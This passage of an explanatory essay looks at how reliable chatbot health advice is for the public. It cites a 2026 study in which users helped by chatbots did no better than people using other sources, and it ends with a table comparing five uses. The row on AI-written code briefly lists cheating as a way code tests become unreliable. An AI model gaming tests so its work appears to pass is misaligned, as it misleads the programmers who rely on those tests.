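Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom recover no matter what it tells them. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a bad headache and 10 of them need to go to hospital. A chatbot that told everyone to rest at home would seem right to the other 990. The company would get excellent ratings, and the hospital that admitted the ten would probably not know they had asked a chatbot. Hardly anyone links the company's record of conversations to the doctors' record of what happened to the patients.

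Researchers can check health advice by using cases with known answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong in a scenario and what the person in it should do. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their choice, such as a search engine.

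When the chatbots received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant medical condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than people who used other sources.

A company that tested its chatbot without users would have measured the wrong outcome. It would have reported 95 per cent accuracy, although two-thirds of the people who used the chatbot failed to identify the medical problem. Part of the difficulty may be that patients don't know which details matter. In a written scenario, a doctor has already picked out the relevant symptoms, but a real user may mention a headache and forget to mention a stiff neck. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently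 wrong, study shows* (2026), the chatbots sometimes changed their advice dramatically after slight changes in wording, and users can't know which wording will get the right answer.

The participants were not ill, and people worried about their own health may ask more questions or take more care. The three models are also well behind today's best. Newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms and at choosing the right action, where the older models scored 56.3 per cent. But the older models could already identify the conditions almost perfectly from a full description, so a higher score on written cases is poor evidence that the public will get better help. A company that claims its new model has solved the problem should repeat the experiment with people.

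Users are unlikely to discover the problem themselves. When the students described earlier got no feedback, they followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right. Users can ask the same question twice in different words and treat conflicting answers as a warning, but matching answers don't prove the advice is right.

People can reasonably use a chatbot to understand a diagnosis, prepare questions for a doctor or find a fact they can check against a leaflet or an official website. Advice about whether to seek care needs more caution. If someone plans to wait and the chatbot's advice is to see a doctor, she will usually lose only some time by following it. If she plans to go and the advice is to stay at home, she should go anyway, because a mistake could kill her and she would have no way to spot it in time.

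### The five uses compared

The table sets out how far each use meets the four conditions, and the degree of reliance that follows.

| Use | Who can see a mistake | When feedback comes | What makes it unreliable | Who can correct it | Reliance the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | Anyone, and weather services in detail | Within days | Few independent extremes | The forecasting centre | Follow by default, with extra sources for small-scale extremes |
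| AI-written code | The programmer, for anything she tests | Seconds for function, months or years for security and upkeep | Faulty tests, cheating and memorised answers | The programmer | Rely on what independent tests cover, and review the rest |
| Sepsis alerts | Hospital staff, in part | Hours or days | Disputed definitions and the effects of treatment | The hospital for thresholds and training, the vendor for the design | Use as a prompt to re-examine, never as an all-clear |
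| Hiring | Nobody, for most wrong rejections | Weeks for interviews, a year or more for performance | No outcomes for rejected applicants | The employer, if it interviews some of them | Use to add candidates, not to reject them |
| Health advice from chatbots | Rarely the user | Often never | Most people recover anyway | The company, which seldom learns the outcome | Use for facts one can check, never as a reason to delay care |
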